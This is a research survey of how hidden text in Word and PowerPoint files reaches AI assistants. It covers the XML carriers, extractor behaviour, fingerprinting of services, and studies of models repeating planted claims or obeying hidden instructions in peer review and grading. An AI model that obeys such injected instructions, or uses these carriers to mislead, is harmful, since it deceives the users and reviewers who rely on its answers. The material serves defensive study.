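```xml
<!-- word/document.xml -->
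<w:hyperlink r:id="rId7">
  <w:r><w:t>Terms of supply</w:t></w:r>
</w:hyperlink>

<!-- word/_rels/document.xml.rels, shortened -->
<Relationship Id="rId7" Type=".../hyperlink"
              Target="MARKER-TARGET" TargetMode="External"/>
```

Word shows the link text "Terms of supply" and reveals the address when the reader points at the link. An extractor that reads only document.xml finds the identifier `rId7` instead of the address. To return the address, it has to look up that identifier in the relationships file.

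The output format can decide whether it does. Liu and colleagues found that pandoc drops the address when it produces plain text but keeps it in Markdown, roughly like this:

```
[Terms of supply](MARKER-TARGET)
```

A developer who switches to Markdown to preserve tables and headings would therefore also send link addresses to the model. Users may want that, for example when they ask an assistant to list a report's sources. Markdown notation at least shows which text is the address, but an address can contain readable words, and a model might treat a company name in one as evidence of who wrote the terms.

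Links whose text differs from their address are too common to treat as suspicious. Liu and colleagues found that such links and four other constructions each appeared in 2.75% to 16.5% of ordinary files of the relevant format.

### Alternate-content branches

Newer versions of Office have features that older ones can't display. To keep a file usable in both, Office can store the same object twice:

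```xml
<mc:AlternateContent>
  <mc:Choice Requires="wps">
    <!-- newer text box containing MARKER-CHOICE -->
  </mc:Choice>
  <mc:Fallback>
    <!-- older text box containing MARKER-FALLBACK -->
  </mc:Fallback>
</mc:AlternateContent>
```

The `Requires` attribute lists the extensions that a program must support to use that `Choice`. Current versions of Word support `wps`, so they display MARKER-CHOICE and ignore the fallback. A program that doesn't support `wps` uses MARKER-FALLBACK.

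The branches normally contain the same words, so an extractor that reads both merely returns a text box twice. An attacker can make them differ by putting a false claim in the fallback or in a `Choice` that requires an extension Office doesn't support. Liu and colleagues confirmed both methods, although only two or three of the nine Word tools returned the unused branch.

To match Office, a program has to check `Requires`. According to Li, Prism keeps only the `Choice`. That works for files that Office writes, but if Prism applies no other test, it would return the wrong text when Office rejects the `Choice`.

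PowerPoint extractors tend to have the opposite problem. Of the five that Li tested, all but Apache Tika dropped the branch that PowerPoint displays, so the model would miss text that the audience could see.

### Embedded workbooks and other objects

Word and PowerPoint files can contain other complete files. If an author embeds an Excel table in a Word report, Word stores the workbook and a picture of the part to display:

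```xml
<w:object>
  <v:shape>
    <v:imagedata r:id="rId8"/>      <!-- picture shown on the page -->
  </v:shape>
  <o:OLEObject Type="Embed" ProgID="Excel.Sheet.12"
               r:id="rId9"/>        <!-- complete workbook -->
</w:object>
```

The reader sees the picture and has to double-click it to open the workbook. The workbook may have other sheets, including ones the author forgot about. For example, an author who embeds ten rows of a budget can end up sending the whole budget.

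If the extractor doesn't open the embedded workbook, the model doesn't receive the workbook's contents, and it receives the table in the picture only if the application also reads images. If the extractor does open the workbook, the model may receive sheets that the reader never opened. An attacker could also replace the picture so that the page shows a different number from the one in the workbook.

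A PowerPoint chart usually has an embedded workbook, but the chart's own part also stores a copy of the numbers. PowerPoint draws the chart from that copy until someone edits the data, so an extractor that reads the workbook instead may return numbers that don't match the slide. In a bound content control, by contrast, the saved copy is the wrong value to extract.

None of the 21 mechanisms that Liu and colleagues confirmed involves an embedded file. The format makes the risk plausible, but they did not show that extractors return text from embedded files.

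### Headers and footers that nothing references

Word displays a header only if a section of the document refers to it:

```xml
<w:sectPr>
  <w:headerReference w:type="default" r:id="rId4"/>
</w:sectPr>
```

If `rId4` points to `header1.xml` and the archive also contains `header2.xml`, which no section references, Word does not display `header2.xml` on any page. An extractor that opens every file named like a header would still return its text. Li therefore treats unreferenced headers, footers, footnotes and endnotes as invisible.

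Word shows a first-page header only if the section that references it also contains the setting `w:titlePg`. When an author turns off "Different First Page", the old header can stay in the file with its reference intact. A program that checks only for the reference would then give the model a header that no longer appears on any page, perhaps one with a previous client's name.

### altChunk

The `w:altChunk` element tells Word to import another document when it opens the file. The standard's entry, reproduced in Microsoft's *AltChunk Class*, allows it in the main text, table cells, comments, headers, footers and notes. Here it imports a web page:

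```xml
<!-- word/document.xml -->
<w:p><w:r><w:t>MARKER-BODY</w:t></w:r></w:p>
<w:altChunk r:id="chunk1"/>

<!-- word/_rels/document.xml.rels, shortened -->
<Relationship Id="chunk1" Type=".../aFChunk"
              Target="import.htm" TargetMode="Internal"/>

<!-- word/import.htm -->
<html><body><p>MARKER-IMPORTED</p></body></html>
```

The reader sees MARKER-BODY followed by MARKER-IMPORTED, and nothing shows that the second came from a web page. An extractor that reads only document.xml returns MARKER-BODY but not MARKER-IMPORTED.

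When an extractor skips text imported through `w:altChunk`, the reader can see text that the model never receives, which is the reverse of what happens with most carriers. An attacker can't use this to give the model an instruction, but can use it to keep a warning or an exception out of the model's answer. For example, a supplier could put a price-increase clause in the imported fragment. The customer's lawyer would find the clause when reading the contract, but an assistant would report no such clause.

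Li tested this kind of omission with a pump manual whose footer gave a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi. Three models received the manual's text without the footer, and all of them answered every time that the manual did not state the limit, which was true of the text they had. A filter for false claims or suspicious instructions would not flag that text.

The standard allows software to skip an import it can't process. The software should then continue with the rest of the file and, if possible, indicate that something is missing. An extractor that returns a plain string may have no obvious place for that warning.

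Supporting `w:altChunk` fully would take considerable work. Microsoft's *2.1.527 Part 1 Section 17.17.2.1, altChunk* lists the types Word accepts, which include HTML, RTF, plain text and other Word documents. It also notes that Word spells the relationship type `aFChunk`, while the standard has `afChunk`, so a program that looks only for the standard's spelling would miss it. In a forum reply, *altChunk html img alt text*, White calls Word's HTML import "a black box" that developers cannot control, so even an extractor that opened the HTML might not return exactly what Word displays.

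Other document software has failed to handle some or all of this imported content. Karamanolev (2012), in *RichTextBox*, reported that a Telerik component omitted all of it, even though Telerik's reporting product could create files that contained it. GemBox's *Support for HTML inserted via altChunk* describes a converter that at first handled only imported Word documents and later added HTML. These are general document tools, so they are only indirect evidence about the extractors that AI applications use. Liu and colleagues' tests could not have found this problem because they required an extractor to return text that Office hides.

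Programs use `w:altChunk` to assemble documents from existing pieces. *Using XHTML in a WordprocessingML document* (Brian, 2006), a post on Microsoft's developer site, says that Office reads `w:altChunk` imports but never creates them. Once someone opens and saves the file in Word, the imported text becomes ordinary paragraphs that any extractor can read. An extractor that skips imports therefore misses this text when people upload an attachment as they received it.

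### Agents that unpack the archive

Coding agents can read parts that ordinary extractors skip. An agent might unzip a report and search every file inside for a company's name, and that search would cover unused headers, field codes and custom XML parts. A sentence planted there could reach the agent's model, though it would be harmless in an application that used a standard extractor.

Reading the raw XML also gives the agent more information about each piece of text. The agent can see that a sentence comes from customXml/item1.xml, check whether a control displays it, and tell the user if the saved value is different. It can also follow a `w:altChunk` link and recover text that an extractor would lose.

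An agent that unpacks a file may still leave some of it unread. In Li's tests, Antigravity missed the pump manual's pressure limit in all ten trials, while Claude Code was never misled. The outcome depended on whether the agent opened the footer. An attacker who plants text in an obscure part needs the agent to read that part, and the user's request affects how likely that is. An agent asked to summarize the report may read only document.xml, while one asked to find every mention of a supplier could search the whole archive.

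## Which hidden content assistants pass to the model

The same Word file can be harmless in one assistant and misleading in another, because products read files differently. Two studies from 2026 measured the differences. In August, Liu and colleagues reported tests of 13 extractors, four APIs and seven web chatbots. In November, Li reported tests of ten extractors, four chat assistants and four coding agents. Both studies checked whether a model gave a wrong answer because of how software had read the file, and neither planted instructions. This is a good way to learn what text the model received, but it doesn't measure how often the model would obey a hidden instruction.

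### How Liu and colleagues found 21 mechanisms

Liu and colleagues started from the OOXML standard, whereas most earlier studies took a known trick, such as white text, and tested where it worked. They divided the standard and Microsoft's extensions to it into 23 chunks and had Claude Opus 4.8 search each one, element by element, for anything that could make Office display one thing while an extractor returned another. Claude proposed 639 candidates and quoted the sentence of the standard that each was based on.

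For each candidate, a language model then wrote a short program to build the smallest Office file that used it. Each file had one marker that Office should display and another that only an extractor should find. This worked for 542 candidates. A script opened the files in Office and took screenshots, and a vision model checked which markers were visible. The hidden marker did not appear on screen in 412 files, and at least one extractor returned it from 163 of those.

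The researchers removed 104 of the 163 files because they repeated a mechanism used in another file, and 38 more because they fell outside the study's scope. That left 21 mechanisms: twelve in Excel, eight in Word and one in PowerPoint. The true number could be higher, since the model may have missed something in the standard and some candidates never became working files.

The 38 exclusions include white and tiny text, which Office still displays, and speaker notes, which have their own area on the screen. The study therefore has no results for the white text that job applicants have hidden in résumés, or for speaker notes in ordinary slide decks.

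### What the extractors returned

Nine of the 13 extractors can read Word files and six can read PowerPoint files. This is how many of them returned each kind of hidden text:

| Carrier | Format | Extractors that returned it |
|---|---|---|
| Run formatted as hidden | Word | 9 of 9 |
| Old value saved in a bound content control | Word | 6 of 9 |
| Text box positioned off the page | Word | 6 of 9 |
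| Unused fallback branch | Word | 3 of 9 |
| Branch that requires an unsupported extension | Word | 2 of 9 |
| Image alternative text | Word | 2 of 9 |
| Link address | Word | 2 of 9 |
| Table description | Word | 1 of 9 |
| Hidden shape | PowerPoint | 5 of 6 |

Where a carrier stores its text determines whether most tools return it or only a few do. Hidden runs, saved values, off-page boxes and hidden shapes all hold ordinary text, which a tool finds by walking through the document. The other carriers keep their text in an attribute, a relationship or an alternate branch, so a tool returns it only if its code handles that structure.

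Choosing a different Word extractor can block some carriers, but not the hidden run. Python-docx returned the hidden run and none of the other seven Word carriers, while markitdown returned six of the eight. This doesn't make python-docx the safe choice, because it returns less hidden text mainly by returning less text overall. Li found that it also drops six kinds of text that readers can see, including headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes.

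Developers often rely on a default text extractor instead of choosing one themselves. In July 2026, Liu and colleagues traced the default extractors of sixteen open-source AI projects. For Word files, six used python-docx, four used markitdown, and four, including the popular frameworks LangChain and LlamaIndex, used docx2txt. All three tools return hidden runs. The researchers read the projects' source code but didn't run the complete applications, so a later step in one of them could still remove the text.

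Li analysed the source code of extractors to find every XML element they can read. An ordinary code search found only two of the 179 kinds of element that python-pptx can read, because the library declares element names in one place and uses them in another. Li therefore wrote an analysis that follows those declarations, then put a unique marker in each place that could hold text and searched the extractors' output for the markers.

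Across Word, PowerPoint and Excel, Li found 19 places where at least one extractor returned text the reader doesn't see, and 12 where at least one dropped text the reader does see. On PowerPoint files, extractors mostly return too much. Of the ten places in these files that hold unseen text, markitdown returned text from nine, Apache Tika from eight and python-pptx from seven. On Word files, extractors mostly return too little, with visible text lost in eight places and unseen text returned in four.

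Castagnaro and colleagues tested five document loaders, the components that bring files into a searchable collection for a model. According to Liu and colleagues, six of their techniques apply to Word files. Their code, which Pajola describes in *PhantomText Toolkit*, hides text by making it transparent or shrinking it to almost nothing, and one variant is named "vanish". The toolkit also disguises visible words, for example by inserting invisible characters or swapping in lookalike letters. Their overall success rate combines all these methods and three file formats, so it can't be used to estimate how often hidden text in a Word file gets through.

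### What the APIs and chatbots repeated

An extractor can return hidden text that never affects the answer, because the application may filter it out or the model may ignore it. To test complete services, Liu and colleagues built 210 documents from excerpts of real financial reports, ten for each mechanism. Some contained a false figure or name that answered a question about the report. Others contained an invented disclosure, such as a liability, that a model might include in a summary. One researcher opened every file in Office to confirm that the planted text did not appear on the screen.

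The researchers gave the documents to four APIs that accept Office files: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese models Kimi K2.6, Qwen-doc-turbo and GLM 5.2. Each API received every document ten times, for a total of 8,400 trials. The planted fact appeared in the answer in 48% of trials with GLM and 76% with Kimi, and the rates for the other two were in between. Two models graded the answers, and their grades matched every time. The researchers also checked 420 answers by hand and found no errors.

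A model could have guessed a planted figure, so the researchers made a clean copy of each document without the hidden content. None of the 840 trials with clean copies produced the planted fact, so the models were getting the false facts from the hidden text. The researchers also moved the planted text into plain view in six documents, and the APIs reported it all 24 times.

The 48% to 76% range counts all 21 mechanisms equally, and twelve of them are in Excel, so it is not a success rate for Word files. It also doesn't estimate how often an attack would work in practice, since an attacker would choose a carrier that works on the target.

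An attacker can test which hidden content a service passes to the model. Liu and colleagues compared eleven services with text extractors on the eight Word carriers, and eight of the services matched an extractor exactly. The web chats of Claude, DeepSeek and Kimi, along with Kimi's API, matched pandoc 3.8.3 with Markdown output, which returns hidden runs, saved values, image alternative text, table descriptions and link addresses. Gemini's web chat matched docx2txt and Apple's textutil, which return hidden runs, saved values, off-page boxes and both kinds of unused branch. The web chats of Qwen and GLM, along with Qwen's API, matched Apache Tika, which returns only hidden runs, saved values and off-page boxes.

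A match doesn't prove that the service uses that extractor, but an attacker doesn't need to know which one it uses. Uploading eight harmless files would be enough to learn that an image description could mislead Claude but probably wouldn't affect Gemini.

### Eight assistants in October 2026

Li tested products as people use them. The chat assistants (Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot) each received a file and a request to summarize it. The coding agents (GitHub's Copilot CLI, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Antigravity) received a more specific task for each file. Li counted an attack as successful if the answer adopted the false reading without mentioning any discrepancy.

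Four of the five attacks used Word or PowerPoint files that earlier sections described. The table gives the number of successes in ten trials:

| System | False certification | Hidden "un" | Limit in the footer | Reordered slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Copilot CLI | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
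| Codex | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Claude Code | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Antigravity | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The fifth attack used a spreadsheet and misled seven of the eight systems in at least nine trials. Across all five attacks, 64% of the 400 trials succeeded.

The file with the false certification used both a hidden run and alternative text, so its results alone don't show which of the two reached the model. The audit report with the hidden "un" used only a hidden run. Gemini, Claude, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Copilot CLI and Codex failed both tests almost every time, so hidden runs do reach the model in all five systems. There is no similar check for alternative text.

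ChatGPT was never misled by hidden text in these 20 trials. The text may never have reached the model, the model may have detected something wrong, or the summary may have left the claim out. Omission is unlikely for the audit report, because the hidden letters changed one of its findings. The most plausible explanation is that the text never reached the model, since Liu and colleagues found that OpenAI's API repeated text from hidden runs only about 5% of the time. But ChatGPT got the reordered slide wrong every time, so whatever keeps out hidden runs doesn't reconstruct what the reader sees.

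These figures come from a small number of documents for each attack, which Li uploaded by hand because the chat assistants have no other way to receive files. Ten successes out of ten show that the attack works reliably with that file, but not that it would work with ten different files. In their web tests, Liu and colleagues instead used ten documents per mechanism and tried each one once. For every combination of chatbot and mechanism, either all ten documents succeeded or none did, which makes it more likely that Li's results would hold for other files.

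### Changing only the extracted text

Commercial assistants don't reveal the text they extract, so a wrong answer could also come from poor reasoning. To rule that out, Li bypassed the assistants and gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 text that markitdown had extracted from four of the attack documents, along with a neutral question about each. In a second condition, Li used text from clean versions of the documents and kept the prompt and questions the same.

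All three models gave the false answer in every trial with the attack text and the correct answer in every trial with the clean text. When the text included the hidden run, they answered that the company had a SOC 2 Type II certification, and when it didn't, they answered that the document mentioned no certification. None of them questioned the text. In the spreadsheet, a display setting made Excel show a total of 1,000,000 as $1,000. Claude Opus 5.5 added up the line items to check the total, but the extractor had also returned those without the display setting, so the sum matched the wrong total.

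The prompt told the models to use only the extracted text, which made it harder for them to express doubt. A model with access to the file could have looked for other evidence. Within those limits, the test is clean and shows that three of the strongest models of late 2026 had no way to recognize the hidden sentence once it reached them as ordinary text.

Something in how ChatGPT reads Word files probably explains its good result. OpenAI's models have no general resistance to hidden claims, since GPT-5.6 repeated the false certification every time Li gave it the extracted text.

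Li then made seven more documents with hidden claims, some of which used white text on a white page instead of a hidden run. Markitdown returned the concealed text from all of them, and the three models repeated it every time. This is the closest either study comes to testing white text in Word, and the test included no commercial assistant.

### Why the ingestion path matters more than the model

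The strongest evidence that the extractor determines which hidden content reaches the model comes from a test of three Claude models. Anthropic's published instructions specify an extractor for each type of Office file, such as pandoc for Word. Liu and colleagues used these extractors to test the documents with Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, which differ greatly in ability. Because all three models received the same text, they repeated planted facts from the same 16 of the 21 hiding mechanisms.

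OpenAI's API gave a similar result. The researchers also ran all the trials with the older GPT-5.4, which repeated hidden text from the same mechanisms as GPT-5.5.

In the opposite case, GLM's website and API both advertise the same model, GLM 5.2, but the website repeated planted facts from five mechanisms that the API didn't, including Word's hidden runs and PowerPoint's hidden shapes. Because the website matched Apache Tika, this difference implies that the API repeated text from only one of the eight Word carriers, the off-page box. A company that tested GLM's website but built its product on the API would have the wrong list of risks.

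ChatGPT repeated text from eleven mechanisms and OpenAI's API from fourteen, but three of the API's fourteen (the hidden run, the saved value in a content control and the off-page box) each worked in only four to six of 100 runs. When the researchers asked the model to return the document's text word for word, the planted value appeared in a small fraction of the runs, while the text around it never changed. The model was apparently receiving different text from run to run, which points to OpenAI's file handling rather than chance in the model's answers.

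Of the 840 combinations of document and API, 826 gave the same result in all ten trials. A language model's choices usually vary more than that, which suggests that the software determined the result before the model began to answer.

The result also depends on the extractor's version. Pandoc 3.8.3 missed the off-page text box in every sample, but pandoc 3.10 always returned it. A developer who installed the update would have exposed the model to text hidden in off-page boxes without changing any code.

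The model does matter when it can choose how to read the file. Gemini's chat assistant repeated the false certification in all ten of Li's trials, but Google's Antigravity, which unpacks files and inspects their parts, never did. Claude's chat assistant and Claude Code differed similarly. Across all five attacks, Antigravity resisted about as well as Claude Code, even though it ran a smaller model.

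Notion, the document application that lets users choose a model, gave the clearest example of how changing only the model can change the ingestion path. All four models that Li tried there started with the same kind of extracted text, but some also used an image of the page. Grok 4.6 used the image for every attack, and no attack succeeded in its 50 trials. GLM-5.3 used it only for the pump manual, the one attack that failed against that model. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never used it, and the attacks succeeded in every trial.

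As more assistants work like agents, results from a fixed path will become less reliable. Claude's chat assistant may already be an example. It read the footer in four of ten trials and rebuilt the reordered slide correctly half the time.

### What vendors say about uploads

Anthropic's *What kinds of documents can I upload to Claude* says that Claude "extracts text only" from documents other than PDFs. For PDFs of up to 100 pages, Claude also analyses images and charts. OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ* describes a similar division for ChatGPT. Neither company says which text it extracts. "Text only" could mean all the text in the file or only the text visible on the page. The description applies to both ChatGPT, which resisted Li's hidden runs, and Claude, which repeated them.

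The vendors confirm that one product can have several ways of reading a file. OpenAI's *Visual Retrieval with PDFs FAQ* says that ChatGPT Enterprise reads the images in a PDF attached to a message, but uses only the text if the user adds the same PDF to a project. Anthropic's API doesn't accept Office files, according to Liu and colleagues. A company that builds on it has to choose its own extractor, so the results for Claude's apps don't apply to that company's product.

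GC AI, which makes an assistant for lawyers, says in *Supported File Types* that the assistant automatically reads tracked changes, revision history and comments in Word files uploaded since August 18, 2025. It processes files uploaded earlier without that material, so two copies of the same contract in one collection could give different answers depending on their upload dates. This is a vendor's description rather than a test result, but other vendors could easily publish the same information.

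### Results by carrier and assistant

The table combines both studies' results for the four best-known chat assistants. "August" is when Liu and colleagues published their results, and "October" is when Li ran the tests, both in 2026. "Yes" means the assistant repeated text from the carrier.

| Carrier | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden run (Word) | No (October); rarely through the API (August) | Yes (August and October) | Yes (August, inferred; October) | Yes (October) |
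| Saved value in a content control (Word) | Rarely through the API (August) | Yes (August) | Yes (August, inferred) | Not tested |
| Off-page text box (Word) | Rarely through the API (August) | No (August) | Yes (August, inferred) | Not tested |
| Unused compatibility branch (Word) | Unclear (August) | No (August) | Yes (August, inferred) | Not tested |
| Image alternative text (Word) | Unclear (August) | Yes (August) | No (August, inferred) | No separate result (October) |
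| Table description (Word) | No (August, inferred) | Yes (August) | No (August, inferred) | Not tested |
| Link address (Word) | Unclear (August) | Yes (August) | No (August, inferred) | Not tested |
| Hidden shape (PowerPoint) | Unclear (August) | Yes (August) | Unclear (August) | Not tested |
| Speaker notes, hidden slides, off-slide text | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| White or tiny text | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
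| Comments and tracked changes | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Gemini's inferred results are based on its match with docx2txt and textutil. The result for ChatGPT and table descriptions is based on the fact that only four services repeated text from that carrier, and those were the four that matched pandoc. "Unclear" means that Liu and colleagues tested the carrier but the extractor matches don't determine the result for that assistant.

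"Not tested" applies to these two studies only. HiddenLayer, for example, tested speaker notes with Gemini in Google Slides, but Gemini's chat may process an uploaded .pptx file differently. Claude very likely receives speaker notes and hidden slides, because markitdown returns both.

There is less evidence about Microsoft 365 Copilot than about the other three assistants, although Microsoft also makes the file formats. Li's tests show that Copilot reads hidden runs and, unlike Gemini, footers. An organization that uses Copilot would have to test the remaining carriers itself.

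## Hidden claims and hidden instructions

The extraction tests by Liu and colleagues and by Li used hidden claims, which work if the model treats the document's content as true. The tests did not measure whether the model follows instructions in the document, which it must do for a hidden instruction to work.

In both cases the concealed text has to reach the model first:

chance of success = chance that the text reaches the model × chance that the model then acts on it

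Tests with planted facts mainly measure the first factor, whether the hidden text reaches the model. For hidden claims, the second factor, whether the model acts on that text, is close to 1, at least when the question touches on the claim, since the three models in Li's controlled test gave the false answer every time. For hidden instructions, it could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the 48% to 76% that Liu and colleagues measured across four APIs is not a success rate for prompt injection. Their results do show where an instruction can't work, because a model can't follow an instruction that the extractor dropped.

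### One supplier, two hidden sentences

Suppose a buyer asks an assistant to compare proposals from three suppliers and recommend one. One supplier has formatted some of the text in its Word file as hidden. That text could contain a false claim that the supplier has a security certification, or an instruction to recommend the supplier.

| Stage | The claim fails if | The instruction fails if |
|---|---|---|
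| Extraction | The extractor drops hidden runs | The extractor drops hidden runs |
| Search, if the application sends the model only relevant passages | The buyer's question has nothing to do with security | The passage around it doesn't match the question |
| Filtering | The filter checks what Word displays | The filter checks what Word displays, or looks for orders |
| Model | Other text contradicts the claim, or certification doesn't matter to the comparison | The model recognizes that the order didn't come from the buyer |
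| Answer | The buyer looks for the certification in the proposal | The buyer compares the proposals independently |

The extractor treats both sentences alike, but a filter that then looks for instructions won't flag a statement about certification.

If the hidden claim works, the answer contains a false statement, and a buyer who looks for the certification in Word won't find it. A successful hidden instruction may leave no false statement to check, because the model can support its recommendation with real strengths from the visible proposal and leave out the weaknesses.

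It is harder to measure whether an assistant obeyed a hidden instruction to recommend a supplier than whether it repeated a hidden claim. A false certification almost never appears in an answer by chance, but the assistant might have recommended the supplier anyway. A researcher has to measure how often the assistant recommends the supplier without the instruction, and has to ask more than once because the recommendation can vary.

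### Obedience tests with Word files

In the largest such test with Word files, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026, *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*) simulated peer review with 180 manuscripts on cardiology and critical care, half preprints and half published papers. They uploaded each one as a Word file to four chat assistants and asked whether to accept or reject it. Then they added a sentence in white type between the abstract and the introduction, asking for the opposite recommendation, and uploaded the file again. In a third round, they used the user prompt to tell the model to disregard and report any recommendation in the manuscript.

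| Model | Changed its recommendation | Changed it despite the warning | Reported the hidden text when warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 99.4% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.8% | 85.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57.2% | 38.9% | 98.8% |

Overall, 608 of 720 recommendations changed without the warning and 553 with it. Detecting the sentence did not reliably stop a model from following it. DeepSeek reported it in most manuscripts and followed it in nearly all of them. Without the warning, only Claude objected, refusing to review 19 manuscripts on ethical grounds.

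In tests in July and August 2025, white text in a Word file reached the model in all four assistants. The 2026 extraction studies didn't test white text in Word files in commercial products.

The models had initially accepted 643 of the 720 submissions, so in most of these trials the hidden sentence asked for a rejection. Those trials tested sabotage, since no author wants a rejection. In the 77 trials where it asked for an acceptance, as a cheating author would, it succeeded 58 times without the warning (75%) and 31 times with it (40%). The warning made little difference to requests for rejection, which succeeded 86% of the time without it and 81% with it. Tomazini and colleagues conclude that warning a model does not meaningfully help, but that conclusion rests mainly on the rejections. The warning cut the success rate for acceptances almost in half, although 77 trials spread unevenly over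 four models is a small sample.

The study also didn't repeat the reviews of clean manuscripts, so some recommendations may have changed by chance. Chance can't explain why DeepSeek rejected all 177 manuscripts it had accepted when they were clean. It could explain some of the 15 recommendations Claude changed among 32 rejected manuscripts, but probably not most, because only three of the 32 changed when the prompt included the warning.

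*Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (Choi, Jun and colleagues, 2026) used four versions of a single urology paper and ran every condition 30 times to account for chance. Tomazini and colleagues cite the study as further evidence that models are susceptible, but it used small models that were already old by 2026, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

Sîli, Küppers and Schnitzler (2025) tested four ways of injecting text into .docx files. Liu and colleagues describe the setting as AI grading and count the study as evidence that such text can affect a task, but give no success rates. The study's title, *Universal Prompt Injection Techniques for Detecting LLM-Based Assignment Fraud*, suggests a different use, in which the teacher hides the text to catch students who give their assignments to a model.

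### Results with newer models

The models that Tomazini and colleagues tested are now well over a year old. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran about 40,000 grading trials with newer models. They inserted an instruction to award full marks into 72 student papers and 72 professional research papers, and had each model grade every version ten times on a ten-point rubric. The models also graded clean copies ten times, which provided the baseline that the peer-review study lacks.

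The instruction raised scores from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point out of ten. Gemini 3 Pro was the most affected of the three. Its scores on the longer papers rose by more than ten percentage points when a long, forceful instruction came at the beginning or in the middle. Scores from GPT-4o mini, the small model included for comparison, rose by nearly 20 percentage points on average.

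The gap between GPT-4o mini and the larger models is good evidence that the model matters, because everything else in the experiment was the same. The gap between this study and the peer-review one is harder to interpret. Wanjura and colleagues used plain text rather than Word files, and a rubric with five criteria leaves less room for a model's answer to change than an open request to accept or reject.

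When models resisted the injected instruction, their responses almost never mentioned it. The rate was 1.4% in the trials with the larger models, so a teacher who got a fair grade would usually not learn that the student had tried to cheat.

AI companies publish their own prompt injection figures in system cards, the reports they release with new models. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, the card for Claude Opus 5 reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The Japanese technology site TechFeed gives the rate for a single attempt as 0.2%. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on the external injection benchmark.

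OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 are similar in size but come from different tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates between 2.94% and 3.77% for indirect attacks on the model's three versions. Direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, succeeded against one version about 0.05% of the time. Both companies' figures date from the summer of 2026, and both companies have since released newer models.

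None of these accounts reports a result for Word or PowerPoint files. The Gray Swan benchmark covers coding, tool use and control of a computer screen. TechRepublic lists uploaded files among the ways an instruction can reach an agent, but doesn't say whether OpenAI tested them.

Results from one setting may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model controlled a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

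Uploaded documents could differ from these settings in two ways. OpenAI's indirect tests put the malicious text in material the model receives through a tool, whereas an application may paste a document's text into the same message as the user's request. The hidden instruction may also be close to what the user wants. If a buyer asks for a recommendation, an order to recommend a certain supplier stands out less than an order to email a file to a stranger. No published test with current models and Word files shows how much either difference matters.

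### Will better training solve the problem?

Hidden instructions may be a temporary problem, because each generation of models seems to resist them better. The evidence mostly supports this for the strongest models. A simple instruction that would have changed most recommendations in 2025 would probably fail in most cases today.

Even if models resist hidden instructions in most cases, attackers can still succeed by sending the same file to many people. Many organizations also run large, repetitive jobs, such as grading and screening, on small models to save money. Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* reports hidden instructions in at least 1% of 200,000 résumés. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

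The objection fails completely for hidden claims. Training against injection teaches a model to treat a document's text as information and take instructions only from the user. A false certification is information, so even a model that perfectly resisted injected instructions would still report it, and it would be right to report the same sentence if it were printed on the page. Li makes the same point about prompt injection detectors, which look for instructions and so pass these files.

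The useful clue is the hidden formatting, and training could teach coding agents that open the XML to report it. Extracted text lacks that formatting. Training could still make models more suspicious in general, so that one might point out, for example, that a proposal mentions a certification once and never names the auditor, but plenty of honest proposals do that too.

Better resistance to hidden instructions also gives attackers a reason to switch to false claims. The supplier doesn't need to ask for a recommendation if it can plant a false delivery record that makes it look like the best choice, because the assistant will then recommend it for what seem to be good reasons.

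Training still prevents some of the worst outcomes, because it is hard to make an assistant search a mailbox or send private files just by stating a false fact. But if the user has already asked for an action, a false fact can be enough to misdirect it. For example, an assistant asked to pay an invoice can send the money to the wrong account if the file contains a false account number.

### A teacher's hidden marker

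Some teachers hide an instruction in an assignment to catch students who submit a chatbot's answer as their own. Scapin (2026), in *Professor’s invisible prompt trap catches 32 students cheating on their midterm*, links to the case of a history professor at Alcorn State University. According to *US Professor Catches 32 Students Cheating Using Hidden AI Prompts*, the class had 35 students, and the white text made AI tools produce nonsensical sentences about Madagascar, which the students copied into their answers. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* applies the same idea to reviewers, using white text at the end of a PDF to request a particular opening phrase.

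Aiersilan (2026), in *Detecting Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste in Homework*, explains why teachers might use hidden instructions to detect AI-written homework. Programs that try to recognize AI writing are unreliable and have penalized people who aren't native English speakers. Watermarks, which mark a model's output so software can identify it later, need the cooperation of the company that runs the model, while a teacher can add a hidden instruction without anyone's help.

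Technically, a teacher's hidden text in an assignment is an indirect prompt injection against the student. The assistant can't distinguish a teacher's good reason from an attacker's bad one, so a model that learns to ignore hidden instructions in files will also ignore the teacher's. The trap may keep working for longer when students copy the assignment into the chat box, because the white text then becomes part of the student's own message, which the model is meant to follow. However, an attentive student could also see it there.

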